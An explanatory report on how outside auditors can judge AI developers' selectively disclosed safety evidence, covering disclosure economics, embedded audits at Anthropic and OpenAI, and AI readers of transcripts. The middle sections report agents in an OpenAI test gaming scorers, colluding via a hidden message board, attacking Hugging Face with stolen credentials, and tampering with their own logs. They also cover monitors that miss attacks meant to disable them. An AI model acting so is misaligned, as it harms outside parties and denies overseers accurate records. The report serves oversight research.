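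Laboratory evidence supports the theory's general idea more than its exact formula. In experiments the review describes, people judged how many of 100 red and blue balls on a screen were blue. They paid more attention when more money was at stake, as the theory predicts. But telling 49 blue balls from 51 is much harder than telling 10 from 90, and the standard measure of information treats both tasks as equally hard. Sampling arithmetic reflects such differences better, since an auditor needs far more transcripts to tell a harm rate of 1% from one of 2% than from one of 50%.

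Some information may also matter less to the auditor than to the public. The review cites a 2018 model by Maćkowiak and Wiederholt in which people prepare too little for rare events when they bear only part of the losses. An auditor is in a similar position if it would lose much less than the public from a catastrophe it missed. It would then put too little effort into looking for the rare harms that a random sample is also least likely to contain.

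## What does a developer show when it knows the auditor will read only part?

Suppose a safe model has a 90% chance of passing any given safety test and a risky model has a 50% chance. A developer has run 100 of these tests, and the auditor has time to read five results. Even a risky model will pass about 50 tests, so if the developer picks the five results, it can show five passes whichever kind of model it has, and the auditor learns nothing from them.

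If the auditor draws five results at random instead, the chance that all five are passes is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, with the safe model and 0.5⁵, or about 3%, with the risky one. Five passes are therefore about 19 times as likely with the safe model, and an auditor who was undecided before should now be about 95% sure that the model is safe. The auditor learns more from the random set, even if the five documents are identical in both cases, because the developer didn't choose them.

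Hand-picked passes become informative once the developer shows so many that a risky model might not have enough. A risky model passes 59 or more of the 100 tests only about 4% of the time, while a safe one almost always does. So 59 hand-picked passes are slightly stronger evidence than passes on five randomly chosen tests, but they take almost twelve times as long to read.

The earlier arithmetic about unread transcripts assumed that the developer didn't try to exploit the auditor's limited time. Economists have studied what happens when someone does, in work on sellers, exam candidates and advocates rather than AI companies.

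### Giving the developer less to choose from

One response is to restrict the developer's choice of what to show. *The Optimal Amount of Discretion to Allow in Disclosure* (Fishman and Hagerty, 1990) models a party that can prove only some of what it knows, and shows that rules limiting its choice of what to disclose can make its disclosures more informative.

A smaller version of the test example shows why this holds only in some circumstances. The auditor now reads one result, considers both kinds of model equally likely, and calls the model safe if the result is a pass. The developer has n results and shows a pass if it has one. If s is the safe model's chance of passing a test and r is the risky model's, the auditor reaches the right verdict with probability

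½ × [1 − (1 − s)ⁿ + (1 − r)ⁿ].

The table compares an easy test with a hard one. The two models pass the easy test 90% and 50% of the time, and the hard test 50% and 10% of the time.

| Results the developer can choose from | Auditor is right, easy test | Auditor is right, hard test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 62% | 78% |
| 3 | 56% | 80% |
| 5 | 52% | 78% |
| 10 | 50% | 67% |
| 50 | 50% | 50% |

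With the easy test, giving the developer any choice of which result to show hurts the auditor, because a safe model would probably have passed anyway and a risky one gets more chances to pass. With the hard test, a safe model fails half the time, so a little choice prevents many false alarms. With three results to choose from, a safe model fails all three only 12.5% of the time, compared with 73% for a risky one. Each result beyond three helps the risky model more than the safe one.

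Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026), in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, call these two forces the imitation effect and the revelation effect. More choice makes it easier for a bad sender to imitate a good one, but it also makes a poor result more revealing. To set the right amount of choice, an auditor has to know roughly how hard the test is. Developers train their models to pass safety tests, so many of these probably resemble the easy test, where the auditor does best by naming the result it wants to see.

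### An experiment with hand-picked evidence

Farina and colleagues tested these ideas on 414 students at Columbia and New York University. In each round, a computer chose a red or a yellow urn with equal probability and drew balls from it, each marked A, B, C or D. In the red urn, 45% of the balls were As and 10% were Ds. In the yellow urn, these percentages were reversed. One student, the sender, saw the urn's color and all the balls drawn, and could show some of them to another student, the receiver. The receiver then stated how likely the urn was to be red. Senders earned more when this guess was higher, and receivers earned more on average when it was accurate.

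The sender could show at most one ball in some groups and at most three in others. The computer drew either that same number of balls, 10, or 50. Both players knew the limit and how many balls were drawn.

When senders could show every ball, they often withheld the bad ones and showed only about two thirds of the number allowed. With 10 or 50 balls to choose from, they showed 95% to 100% of the number allowed, but picked better balls. On a scale where an A counts as 4 and a D or a missing ball as 1, a random choice would have averaged 2.5. Senders who could show three balls averaged 2.27 when they had only three, 3.24 when they had 10 and 3.54 when they had 50. Forcing them to show exactly three would have changed very little when they had 10 or 50, since nearly all of them already did. Similarly, an auditor gains little from requiring a developer to submit five test results if the developer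 can choose which five.

Receivers understood part of this. When the sender had only one ball to show, receivers who saw an A put the chance of a red urn at 82% on average, which is correct. When the sender chose which of 50 balls to show, the average guess was 64%. But a yellow urn produces at least one A in 50 draws more than 99% of the time, so an A from a sender who always shows the best ball is almost no evidence of a red urn, and the guess should be about 50%. Some senders did not always show their best ball, which justified a slightly higher guess, but even allowing for this, receivers in that group guessed about 10 percentage points too high.

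Farina and colleagues measured how much information reached the receiver by the correlation between the urn's color and the receiver's guess, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). They also calculated what an ideal receiver who knew how senders actually behaved could have achieved.

| Balls the sender could choose from | One shown: actual | One shown: ideal receiver | Three shown: actual | Three shown: ideal receiver |
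|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only as many as it could show | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| 50 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.39 |

Farina and colleagues conclude that showing more evidence always helps the receiver. Their theory supports this, as does the large improvement when a sender with 10 balls showed three instead of one. When the sender had 50 balls, however, the actual correlation fell from 0.23 to 0.15. The difference was not statistically significant, but the result does not support the idea that an auditor can overcome heavy selection by reading a few more hand-picked items.

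The results with 50 balls would have been worse if every sender had played to win. Theory predicted that an ideal receiver who saw three balls would achieve only 0.22. The actual figure was 0.39, mainly because about 17% of senders showed their best balls when the urn was red but not when it was yellow. They earned 51 points a round, compared with 65 for the senders who followed the theory. Farina and colleagues interpret their restraint as an aversion to deceiving people. An auditor would be unwise to rely on the same restraint from a company with a product to release.

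*Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, another laboratory experiment, also found that senders misjudged how receivers would react. Senders revealed more unfavorable information when they had two attributes to disclose instead of one, because they expected that showing only one would make receivers suspicious about the other. Receivers did not become more skeptical.

Unlike the students, who always knew how many balls the sender had, real auditors may not know how much evidence a developer has. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026) models a situation closer to an audit. Both sides see the result of a first test, and the sender can then run more tests in private. The receiver learns of an extra test only if the sender discloses its outcome.

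### When the best result is good evidence

Selection can also help the auditor. In the earlier bell-curve example, an auditor who knows that a score is the best of ten runs can correct it by subtracting about 0.08. The corrected score is more accurate than a single run picked at random, because its standard deviation is about 0.03 rather than 0.05.

*Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) shows when the best of several runs varies less than an ordinary run. This happens when luck follows a bell curve, because extremely lucky runs are so rare that the best of ten nearly always falls within a narrow band. If luck instead follows an exponential distribution, which has a longer tail of very high values, the best run varies more than an ordinary one. If a single run has a standard deviation of 0.05, for example, the best of ten has a standard deviation of about 0.06.

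Di Tillio and colleagues prove that when the auditor sees one result, reporting the best of several runs helps the auditor if the noise has a thinner upper tail than the Gumbel distribution, and hurts if it has a thicker one. Statisticians use the Gumbel distribution to describe maximum values. With Gumbel noise, reporting the best run raises the score by a fixed amount and leaves its accuracy unchanged.

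Their examples include the *agrégation*, the French examination for teaching posts, in which candidates draw two subjects at random and answer on the one they prefer. Whether examiners learn more about a candidate this way than from a single compulsory subject depends on how the candidate's performance varies across subjects.

Di Tillio and colleagues also find that a reader can gain by limiting how much evidence it reads. If the sender may submit any amount of evidence, unraveling leads it to disclose everything, and the reader has the burden of reading it all. If the reader commits to reading one result, the sender runs many tests in the hope of getting an excellent result. When tests are easy to run and the noise resembles a bell curve, the reader can learn enough from that one result to make up for everything it didn't read.

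An AI auditor could rarely use this result, because it requires the auditor to work out how many runs the developer made, and a wrong number can cause a large error. If the auditor corrects for ten runs when there were a hundred, it overestimates the model's score by about 0.05, which is as large as the typical error of a single random run. On a pass-or-fail test, if the developer has too many runs to choose from, a pass also tells the auditor almost nothing, because a safe model and a risky one will both almost certainly have passed at least once.

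Even a perfectly corrected score may not measure what the auditor needs to know. The theory assumes that a better model does better in all its runs, so its best run indicates how the others went. But if a model behaves well in 999 runs and sabotages the thousandth, its best run will look excellent and won't reveal the sabotage.

### Two advocates who want opposite things

Courts deal with selected evidence partly by hearing both sides. In *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention*, Cao and Sun (2026) ask how an institution that can't force either side to disclose should divide space between them.

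In one example, one fifth of all observations are 9s and four fifths are 4s, so the true average is 5. Two advocates each hold a large pool of these observations. One wants the reader's estimate to be high and shows only 9s, while the other wants it to be low and shows only 4s. If the reader sees equal numbers of each, the average of what they see is 6.5.

Cao and Sun solve this by giving the two advocates equal space in advance and tying each piece of space to a particular observation. An advocate who withholds an observation leaves that observation's space empty. The first advocate can then fill only a fifth of its space, because only a fifth of its observations are 9s, and the second can fill four fifths. Of the observations the reader sees, 20% are 9s and 80% are 4s, so they average 5. The two sides balance at 5 because the 9s are 4 above it and fill a fifth of one side's space (4 × 1/5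 = 0.8), while the 4s are 1 below it and fill four fifths of the other's (1 × 4/5 = 0.8).

If the advocates can give their unused space to the observations they show, the answer returns to 6.5, because the first advocate can give its few 9s as much prominence as the second gives its many 4s. Equal space is right in this case because both sides draw on the same kind of evidence. A side whose favorable evidence is more extreme should get less than half the space.

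"Attention" in the paper's title means the influence the institution assigns to each item, not the time anyone spends reading it. The model also assumes a naive reader, who averages the items shown and infers nothing from what is missing. Cao and Sun acknowledge that experiments show readers are not skeptical enough, which is a weaker finding than the model's assumption that they ignore selection altogether.

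An AI developer under audit usually has no opponent. If only the first advocate took part, the reader would see only 9s. Tying the space to particular observations would not help unless the reader noticed that four fifths of it was empty, which an auditor with the list of spaces would. Outside testers or a whistleblower could argue the other side, but each advocate has its own pool of evidence, whereas almost all the evidence about a frontier model belongs to the developer.

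Adding an opponent can also make decisions worse. In *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, Fluet and Lanzi find that this happens in court disputes without suitable safeguards, when each side can question the other to persuade the court that the other has withheld something.

### When more documents leave a reader knowing less

A developer can also influence what the auditor learns by adding evidence. Extra documents can make a problem harder to find, because an auditor often can't tell which ones to skip. Suppose ten documents in a pile of 1,000 reveal a serious problem, and the auditor has time to read 100 at random. It has a 65% chance of reading at least one of the ten. If the developer adds 9,000 routine documents, the chance falls to about 10%.

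A screen largely solves this version of the problem. If it flagged nine of the ten important documents and 1% of the others, it would flag about 109 of the 10,000, so the auditor could read nearly all of them and find about eight important ones. But if 1,000 of the added documents resembled the important ones closely enough to be flagged, the screen would flag about 1,100, and 100 close checks would find fewer than one important document on average. Documents that look important but aren't, such as minor security alerts written in the same terms as serious ones, therefore hinder the auditor more than the total number of documents does.

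The way a developer presents a fact can also hide it. *Limited attention, information disclosure, and financial reporting* (Hirshleifer and Teoh, 2003) models how the form of a company's accounts affects share prices when investors have limited attention. It covers how far a report combines separate figures and how much freedom companies have over "pro forma" earnings, which are profits a company calculates by its own rules. According to lecture slides on this work from Duke University (2025), traditional accounting research treats two signals with the same content as equivalent, although investors may perceive them differently.

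Both practices have counterparts in safety reports. Suppose a developer tests its monitor with 1,000 planted attacks. The monitor catches 882 of 900 routine attacks, or 98%, but only 18 of 100 attempts to disable the monitor. The combined catch rate is 90%, which hides this serious weakness. If the developer leaves out the 100 attempts as unrealistic, it can report 98%. A full table in an appendix would show both catch rates, but a hurried reader might see only the headline figure.

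Farina and colleagues suggest that where readers' attention is the limiting factor, a regulator could require a summary of the evidence, like the nutrition labels on American food. They add that summarizing loses information and that someone has to be able to verify the summary figures. A useful label for the monitor would have to give its catch rate for each type of attack, and the auditor would have to be able to recalculate those rates from the records.

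Limited attention also weakens the pressure to disclose. In *Disclosure to a Credulous Audience* (Hirshleifer, Lim and Teoh, 2004), observers divide their attention between the signals they receive and what a failure to disclose implies. As a result, disclosure is incomplete and observers are too optimistic. An auditor who receives a long list of files faces the same trade-off, because reading them leaves less time to work out what is missing.

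Bertomeu, Hu and Liu (2023), in *Disclosure and Investor Inattention*, find that companies become more likely to disclose as investors pay more attention, but only up to a point, after which more attention makes disclosure less likely.

Fishman and Hagerty (2003) show that a company may also not disclose information voluntarily if too few customers would understand it, and that a legal requirement to disclose then benefits at least some customers. They expect such requirements to be most common for information that is hard to understand. Much of the evidence about AI models is hard to understand, and an expert auditor can help by interpreting it for people who don't understand it. All these papers study investors and customers, so they give reasons to expect the same effects in AI audits but don't measure how large those effects would be.

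### Deliberate flooding and ordinary disorder

When an auditor receives too much material, the developer may be flooding it with documents to use up its time. The records may also just be messy, because employees created them for their own work and didn't expect an outsider to read them. For example, two teams might use different names for the same server, or an automated system might save the same log five times.

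Deliberate obstruction and ordinary disorder can look the same to an auditor, and they waste the same amount of time. To tell them apart, the auditor needs to know how the developer's own staff find documents. If employees have an index or a search tool that the developer didn't share, the difficulty is at least partly the developer's choice. If employees get lost in the records too, disorder is the more likely explanation. That disorder is also an audit finding, because staff who can't find their own records will struggle to investigate an incident.

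The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI had more material than they could read, so volume is a real obstacle to auditing an AI developer. AI agents produce long records whenever they work, so even complete, tidy logs of a large incident will overwhelm a small team with a week to read them. Volume alone is therefore not evidence that a company is deliberately flooding auditors with material, or even that its records are disorganized.

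## What have auditors inside the companies found, and what could they not check?

By the end of August 2026, outsiders had completed two audits inside frontier AI developers, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI. Both companies agreed to more in the autumn. The table lists these engagements, except METR's October study of how fast Anthropic is improving its models.

| Engagement | Scale | Subject | Main limit or concern |
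|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, March 2026 | One person, three weeks | Monitoring and security of internal agents | Covered only some of the systems |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, July and August 2026 | Three people, six days | Seven questions about the Hugging Face incident | No queries to the main model |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, agreed November 2026 | Six people, four months | Four claims about models subverting controls | Only agreed models, periods and questions |
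| METR at OpenAI, agreed November 2026 | One training run at first | Misbehavior that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce at OpenAI, due to start December 2026 | Six weeks | OpenAI's own alignment tests | No published results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI, agreed November 2026 | Researchers working at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
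| Accenture at Anthropic, announced September 2026 | Staff of Faculty, its AI business | Safeguards and model behavior | Anthropic pays it and is its business partner |

### One person at Anthropic

In March 2026, David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its internal agents. Charnock and colleagues count this as the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. Anthropic gave Rein substantial access to systems and information, and its staff answered questions and gave feedback throughout.

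METR (2026) reported that Rein found several new vulnerabilities and that Anthropic had since fixed some of them. Anthropic's sabotage risk report on its Claude Opus 4.6 model describes many of the systems he attacked, and METR judged that none of the vulnerabilities severely undermined the report's main claims. The exercise also produced a small test of how well someone can think up attack strategies, along with recordings of agents carrying out covert attacks.

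The vulnerabilities Rein found are actual flaws, so they are stronger evidence than the reassurance about the main claims. That reassurance depends on what one person thought to try in three weeks on part of the systems.

A single tester also can't estimate how many flaws are left, but two testers working separately could by comparing their findings. If each found eight flaws and four were the same, each would have found half of what the other found, which suggests a total of about 16. This estimate would probably be too low, because both testers tend to miss flaws that are hard to find.

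### Three people and the Hugging Face incident

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the audit at OpenAI. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August.

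The auditors and OpenAI agreed on seven questions to investigate about the period from 26 June to 13 July. The first six were which models took part in the attack, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, and whether they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their behavior.

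In that test, called ExploitGym, an agent has to retrieve a piece of data by exploiting a specific security flaw in a program. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be exploited through the intended flaw. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through a shared software repository, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. Many had impossible tasks and looked for a way to trick the program that scored them.

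About 700 agents went on to attack Hugging Face. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers. Agents recognized in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group.

### What the investigators could not see

About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigators could not query the research model. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either.

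Not having the model made it harder for the investigators to answer OpenAI's own question about the test. They concluded that impossible tasks drive agents to look for ways to cheat, which fits what the agents wrote. The direct way to check this would be to give the same model only solvable tasks and see whether it still cheated. The investigators couldn't do that, so they could study only what the agents had already done.

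The investigators also depended on OpenAI for data. On the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. That search could miss agents that used the message board without attacking anyone. When the investigators pointed out that their data were incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and gave them 1,196 transcripts found by a simple search for any use of the board. They already had some of these.

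The original plan was for a single two-day visit, but the investigators needed a third visit to correct a misreading. They had taken the word "PHASEONE" in the messages for a stage of a project, when it was an agent's name, usually that of an agent that had directed hundreds of others.

To check whether the transcripts were complete, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of relevant activity on the board. This is a good check because the board is a separate record from the transcripts. By the 3/n rule, finding the transcripts for all 100 messages would put the share of messages from missing agents below about 3%. But many transcripts lacked short stretches of activity, so the investigators estimated they had a bit over 90% of what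 the agents did on the board.

Agents had also tampered with the record of their own commands in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. The investigators found only small, obvious experiments and no sign of successful large-scale tampering. They expect the true number to be somewhat higher, because their search missed some cases, including one by the agent that had started the message board.

In models of verifiable disclosure, evidence can't be faked, but here the agents under investigation had started faking it without the developer's involvement. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, but that statement doesn't cover changes made by the agents. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, but by 19 July agents had gained administrator control of systems that ran the repository. The investigators think it unlikely that agents altered the messages, but they can't rule it out.

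### What they could not read

Most of the roughly 1,300 transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. Even if they averaged only one million tokens, or about 750,000 words, each would take about 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Reading all of them would take one person more than 30 years of full-time work. Three people working ten hours a day for six days could read fewer than four transcripts in their combined 180 hours.

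The investigators therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol agents do most of the reading. OpenAI eventually let them process 400 million tokens a minute, enough in principle to read 1,300 transcripts of that length in just over three minutes. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators could only spot-check.

They caught some serious mistakes. One agent left out a large amount of data when it drafted a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. These agents also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. An agent in the incident had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private project, with a description that made it look harmless. The summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second AI reviewer suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because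 other agents on the message board had approved the change.

GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models under investigation. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis, but they were not confident they would have detected one.

The findings that depend least on the AI's judgment are the most reliable, such as the existence of the message board and the approximate number of messages. Findings about motives are less certain. Under a narrow definition, at least 20% of agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, but earlier estimates with looser criteria were about 50%.

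### What the investigation left out

OpenAI and the investigators agreed to exclude several subjects, including how well the company's safeguards worked, how far the security breach went, how the behavior arose in training, and whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. The investigators also did not check OpenAI's report on the incident, which they had not seen before it came out.

The investigators also did not examine whether the incident was part of a pattern. In November, California sued OpenAI, and ITPro reports that the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The investigation can't confirm or refute the lawsuit's allegation. OpenAI researchers did tell the investigators that the models had tended to set up unauthorized message boards since at least May.

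Six days was enough to establish the basic facts, but METR has argued that a full investigation should also trace misbehavior to particular training runs and ask whether the developer's fixes address the cause. The Decoder reports that METR expects this to take weeks or months.

OpenAI had the right to redact any non-public information. The investigators' private report to the company contained more than 100 excerpts of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others. They said that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to their conclusions.

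They also disclosed that METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and that they knew their report could discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. These concerns influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, although they stand by their main claims. The concerns gave them a reason to be less critical of the developer, but readers can't tell which passages were affected.

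### The dismissed employees

In October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers who, according to thezvi, had been closely involved with the Hugging Face report. An OpenAI spokesperson quoted by CNBC (2026) said they were fired for "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information".

Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. OpenAI disputed this account and said it was finalizing contracts with outside assessors and remained committed to working closely with independent safety organizations.

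Both accounts could be partly right, because a message to an evaluator can also break a confidentiality rule. The public statements don't show what the three shared or how clear the rules were. Even if the dismissals were justified, they give other employees a reason to say less to auditors.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose ten engineers know about a problem and each has a 30% chance of mentioning it to an auditor. An auditor that talks to all ten has a 97% chance of hearing about it. If fear cuts each engineer's chance to 5%, the auditor's chance falls to 40%. If the auditor is also allowed to talk to only three of the ten, it falls to 14%.

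### What OpenAI agreed to in November

The largest of the agreements that OpenAI announced on 16 November is with Apollo Research. It provides for six people for four months, or about 500 working days, compared with 18 for the Hugging Face investigation. Apollo will examine whether models try to subvert the methods that OpenAI uses to align and control them or their successors.

thezvi quotes the four claims that Apollo will assess. They are that training did not incentivize subversion, that strong tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. The claim about tests is probably the easiest to check, because Apollo can run tests of its own. To check the claim about detection, it needs examples of subversive reasoning, and examples made for the purpose may be easier to detect than the real thing. Apollo will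 publish one report on training and one on the other three claims.

Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that Apollo can study code, training data, records of some training processes and intermediate versions of models, but only for the models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI. OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but it promised not to do so simply because the information was unfavorable. Apollo may have trouble holding OpenAI to that promise, because nearly all internal evidence is confidential and OpenAI will often have other grounds for withholding an unfavorable document.

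OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may speak to. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR.

The rule on company attestations also limits what Apollo can publish from the conversations it does have. Suppose an approved engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week, but Apollo can't find the gap in the logs and OpenAI declines to attest to it. Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined and how that limits Apollo's conclusions. Readers won't know whether the engineer was wrong, OpenAI couldn't establish the facts, or OpenAI preferred not to confirm them.

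METR's agreement covers less of the company but gives METR more freedom to investigate. METR will look for misaligned behavior, meaning behavior the developer didn't intend, in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. It chooses what to investigate within that run, so it can look for problems that OpenAI's claims don't mention. It will have access to versions of the model saved during the run, records of what the model did in training and tests, and the monitoring records.

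OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. Mother Jones quotes METR as saying in October that outside experimenters would ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. METR and OpenAI have tentatively agreed on an assessment of the company's monitors but have not settled its scope.

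Transluce will examine the tests that OpenAI runs after training to detect problems such as deception. It accepts no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI must also approve each member of the team. Transluce can study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models. The complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

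That restriction could keep some of the most important findings from the public. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. If Transluce found similar behavior in an internal-only model, the committee would learn of it but the public would not. A second assessment, lasting about eight weeks in early 2027, is meant to cover how OpenAI uses test results to decide whether to release a model.

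Goodfire's work looks more like consulting than auditing. Its specialists in interpretability, the study of how models work internally, will help OpenAI monitor training runs and fix problems. Their findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. thezvi compares the arrangement to contract work and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned down the offer.

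These agreements were too new to have produced findings by late November. Transluce's six weeks, for example, will run into January 2027.

### How far this falls short of an employee's access

OpenAI says its terms balance deep access, security, confidentiality and the independence of the assessments, and that it developed them with input from the assessors. NPR quotes Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, as saying the company is giving access to "some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use". OpenAI also says assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list.

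Critics compare the terms with the employee-like access Sam Altman promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objected to the lack of access to internal messages. She also objected to the limits on interviews, because employees "tell you what you're missing". Balesni recalled that outside auditors were negotiating over small improvements in access during his last week at OpenAI, and that he asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's promise.

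Apollo Research argued in September that meaningful outside testing requires access equivalent to an employee's. Its own agreement does not meet that standard, and Apollo describes it as a pilot "towards" embedded evaluations.

The missing access affects some questions more than others. Apollo can test whether a model subverts controls without reading anyone's messages. But an auditor that sees only agreed material and speaks only to approved staff is unlikely to find a problem that nobody thought to include in the agreement. Charnock and colleagues recommend shifting the burden to developers, so that auditors get whatever they ask for unless the developer gives them a specific reason for refusing.

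### Accenture's ties to Anthropic

Accenture is the first embedded evaluator that Anthropic named. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI unit, will test safeguards and assess whether models behave in line with human values. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years.

Tom's Guide reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* that the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess.

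This objection is stronger than the usual complaint that the audited company pays the auditor. An ordinary auditor that publishes an unwelcome report might lose the next audit, but Accenture could also lose the partnership, which may be worth more to it than the audit work.

Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards for access or reporting and no settled way to fund independent evaluation. It did not comment for CNBC's article, but it said in its September announcement that it was paying Accenture directly because the work is important and urgent. In the long term, it thinks governments or a pooled fund should pay.

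Nonprofit auditors don't take a fee, but developers can still influence them in other ways. Under an unpaid agreement, METR assessed whether Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 could speed up AI research, but Anthropic could review and edit the public summary, subject to METR's approval of the final text.

### The auditors' money and staff

METR announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. It has fewer than 50 full-time employees. Kevin Werbach, who directs a research lab on accountable AI at the University of Pennsylvania, told CNBC that the evaluation field is "not robust enough right now".

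METR may now lack people more than money. Besides its two planned assessments at OpenAI and its work on the pace of research at Anthropic, it was investigating incidents in which Anthropic's models had broken into outside organizations' systems. Each project requires people who can understand an unfamiliar company's systems.

Auditors sometimes have to turn work down. Apollo gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected that the necessary experiments would take significant time to develop, according to the model's safety documentation, quoted in miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*.

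Computing costs also keep auditors dependent on developers. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI among the companies that have given METR access and tokens. In the Hugging Face investigation, Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 of free credits in six days. At that rate, 250 working days would cost almost $17 million, more than METR received in contributions in 2024.

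## Can AI systems read the evidence for the auditor?

When three outsiders investigated the Hugging Face incident, AI agents did most of the reading for them. Other auditors of large AI developers will probably have to work this way, because nobody can read millions of pages in a few weeks. If they do, they need to know how many problems an AI reader misses, how many of the problems it reports aren't real, and how much of their own time it takes to check both.

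### From a record to a confirmed finding

A useful AI reader gives a verdict and points to the evidence for it, so that someone else can check. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, Sauron, which checks AI agents' work against a list of requirements.

In one example, a user asked an agent to track February spending and update a report on savings for a house. The agent said it had done so. One requirement was that the report's total for Amazon purchases match the account data. A model searched the record of the agent's actions and the files the agent left behind, retrieving a small piece at a time. It found a total of $1,147 in the report and $1,832.48 in the account data, and submitted each figure as a claim with its exact location.

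Sauron then retrieves the passage at each location. Ordinary code compares exact values such as these totals. If a claim needs interpretation, a separate model call, given only the claim and the passage, judges whether the passage supports the claim. Sauron rejects unsupported claims, accepts a verdict only if the confirmed claims justify it, and stores those claims with the verdict.

A human auditor could follow the same pointers. If an AI reader reports that an agent used a stolen password at a particular line of a transcript, the auditor might check that line in one minute instead of reading the whole transcript in ten. But the auditor could then miss an earlier passage showing that the agent had permission to use the password.

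People still need to check these findings. In *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), AI judges labeled agents' work as grounded or ungrounded in the evidence. Two human reviewers checked a sample of 60 labels of each kind. Both confirmed all 60 "grounded" labels, but one confirmed only 32 of the "ungrounded" labels and the other only 30. If an auditor had published the "ungrounded" labels unchecked, about half of its accusations would have been unsupported.

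When an AI reader finds nothing, it has no passage to point to, so a person can check the result only by reading the material again. In *Real-World Evaluation of an AI Agent Drafting Translational Impact Summaries* (2026), two reviewers kept 90% and 86% of an AI agent's findings, some after editing, and added none of their own. The study acknowledges that this does not show what the agent missed. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) did look for misses. An author reread 29 chat turns that automatic detectors had not flagged and found mistreatment of the AI in four of them, or 14%. With so few turns, the true share could be from about 6% to 31%.

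### How many faults AI readers find

Sanayei and colleagues planted 13 kinds of fault in records of agents' work, including fabricated claims and attempts to game the task. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as the reader, Sauron detected 97% of the faults and raised false alarms on 2% of the matching clean records. This task resembles reading a developer's agent transcripts but is easier, because Sauron had a list of requirements to check, the faults came from templates, and the agents were personal assistants whose typical run had only about 50 recorded events.

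Real errors were harder to find. On 148 records with 841 errors that people had marked, Sauron with the same model located 73% of the errors in one group of records and 43% in the other. It got both the location and the type right for 44% and 10% of them, respectively.

Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, tested AI readers on code, reported results and data. In the main tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra read work by Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. These are the detection and false alarm rates from both studies:

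| Task | Faulty items flagged | Clean items flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Planted faults in agents' work (Sanayei and colleagues) | 97% | 2% |
| Short programs, eight readings (Dong) | 30% | 16% |
| Short programs, twenty readings by three families of models (Dong) | 48% | 36% |
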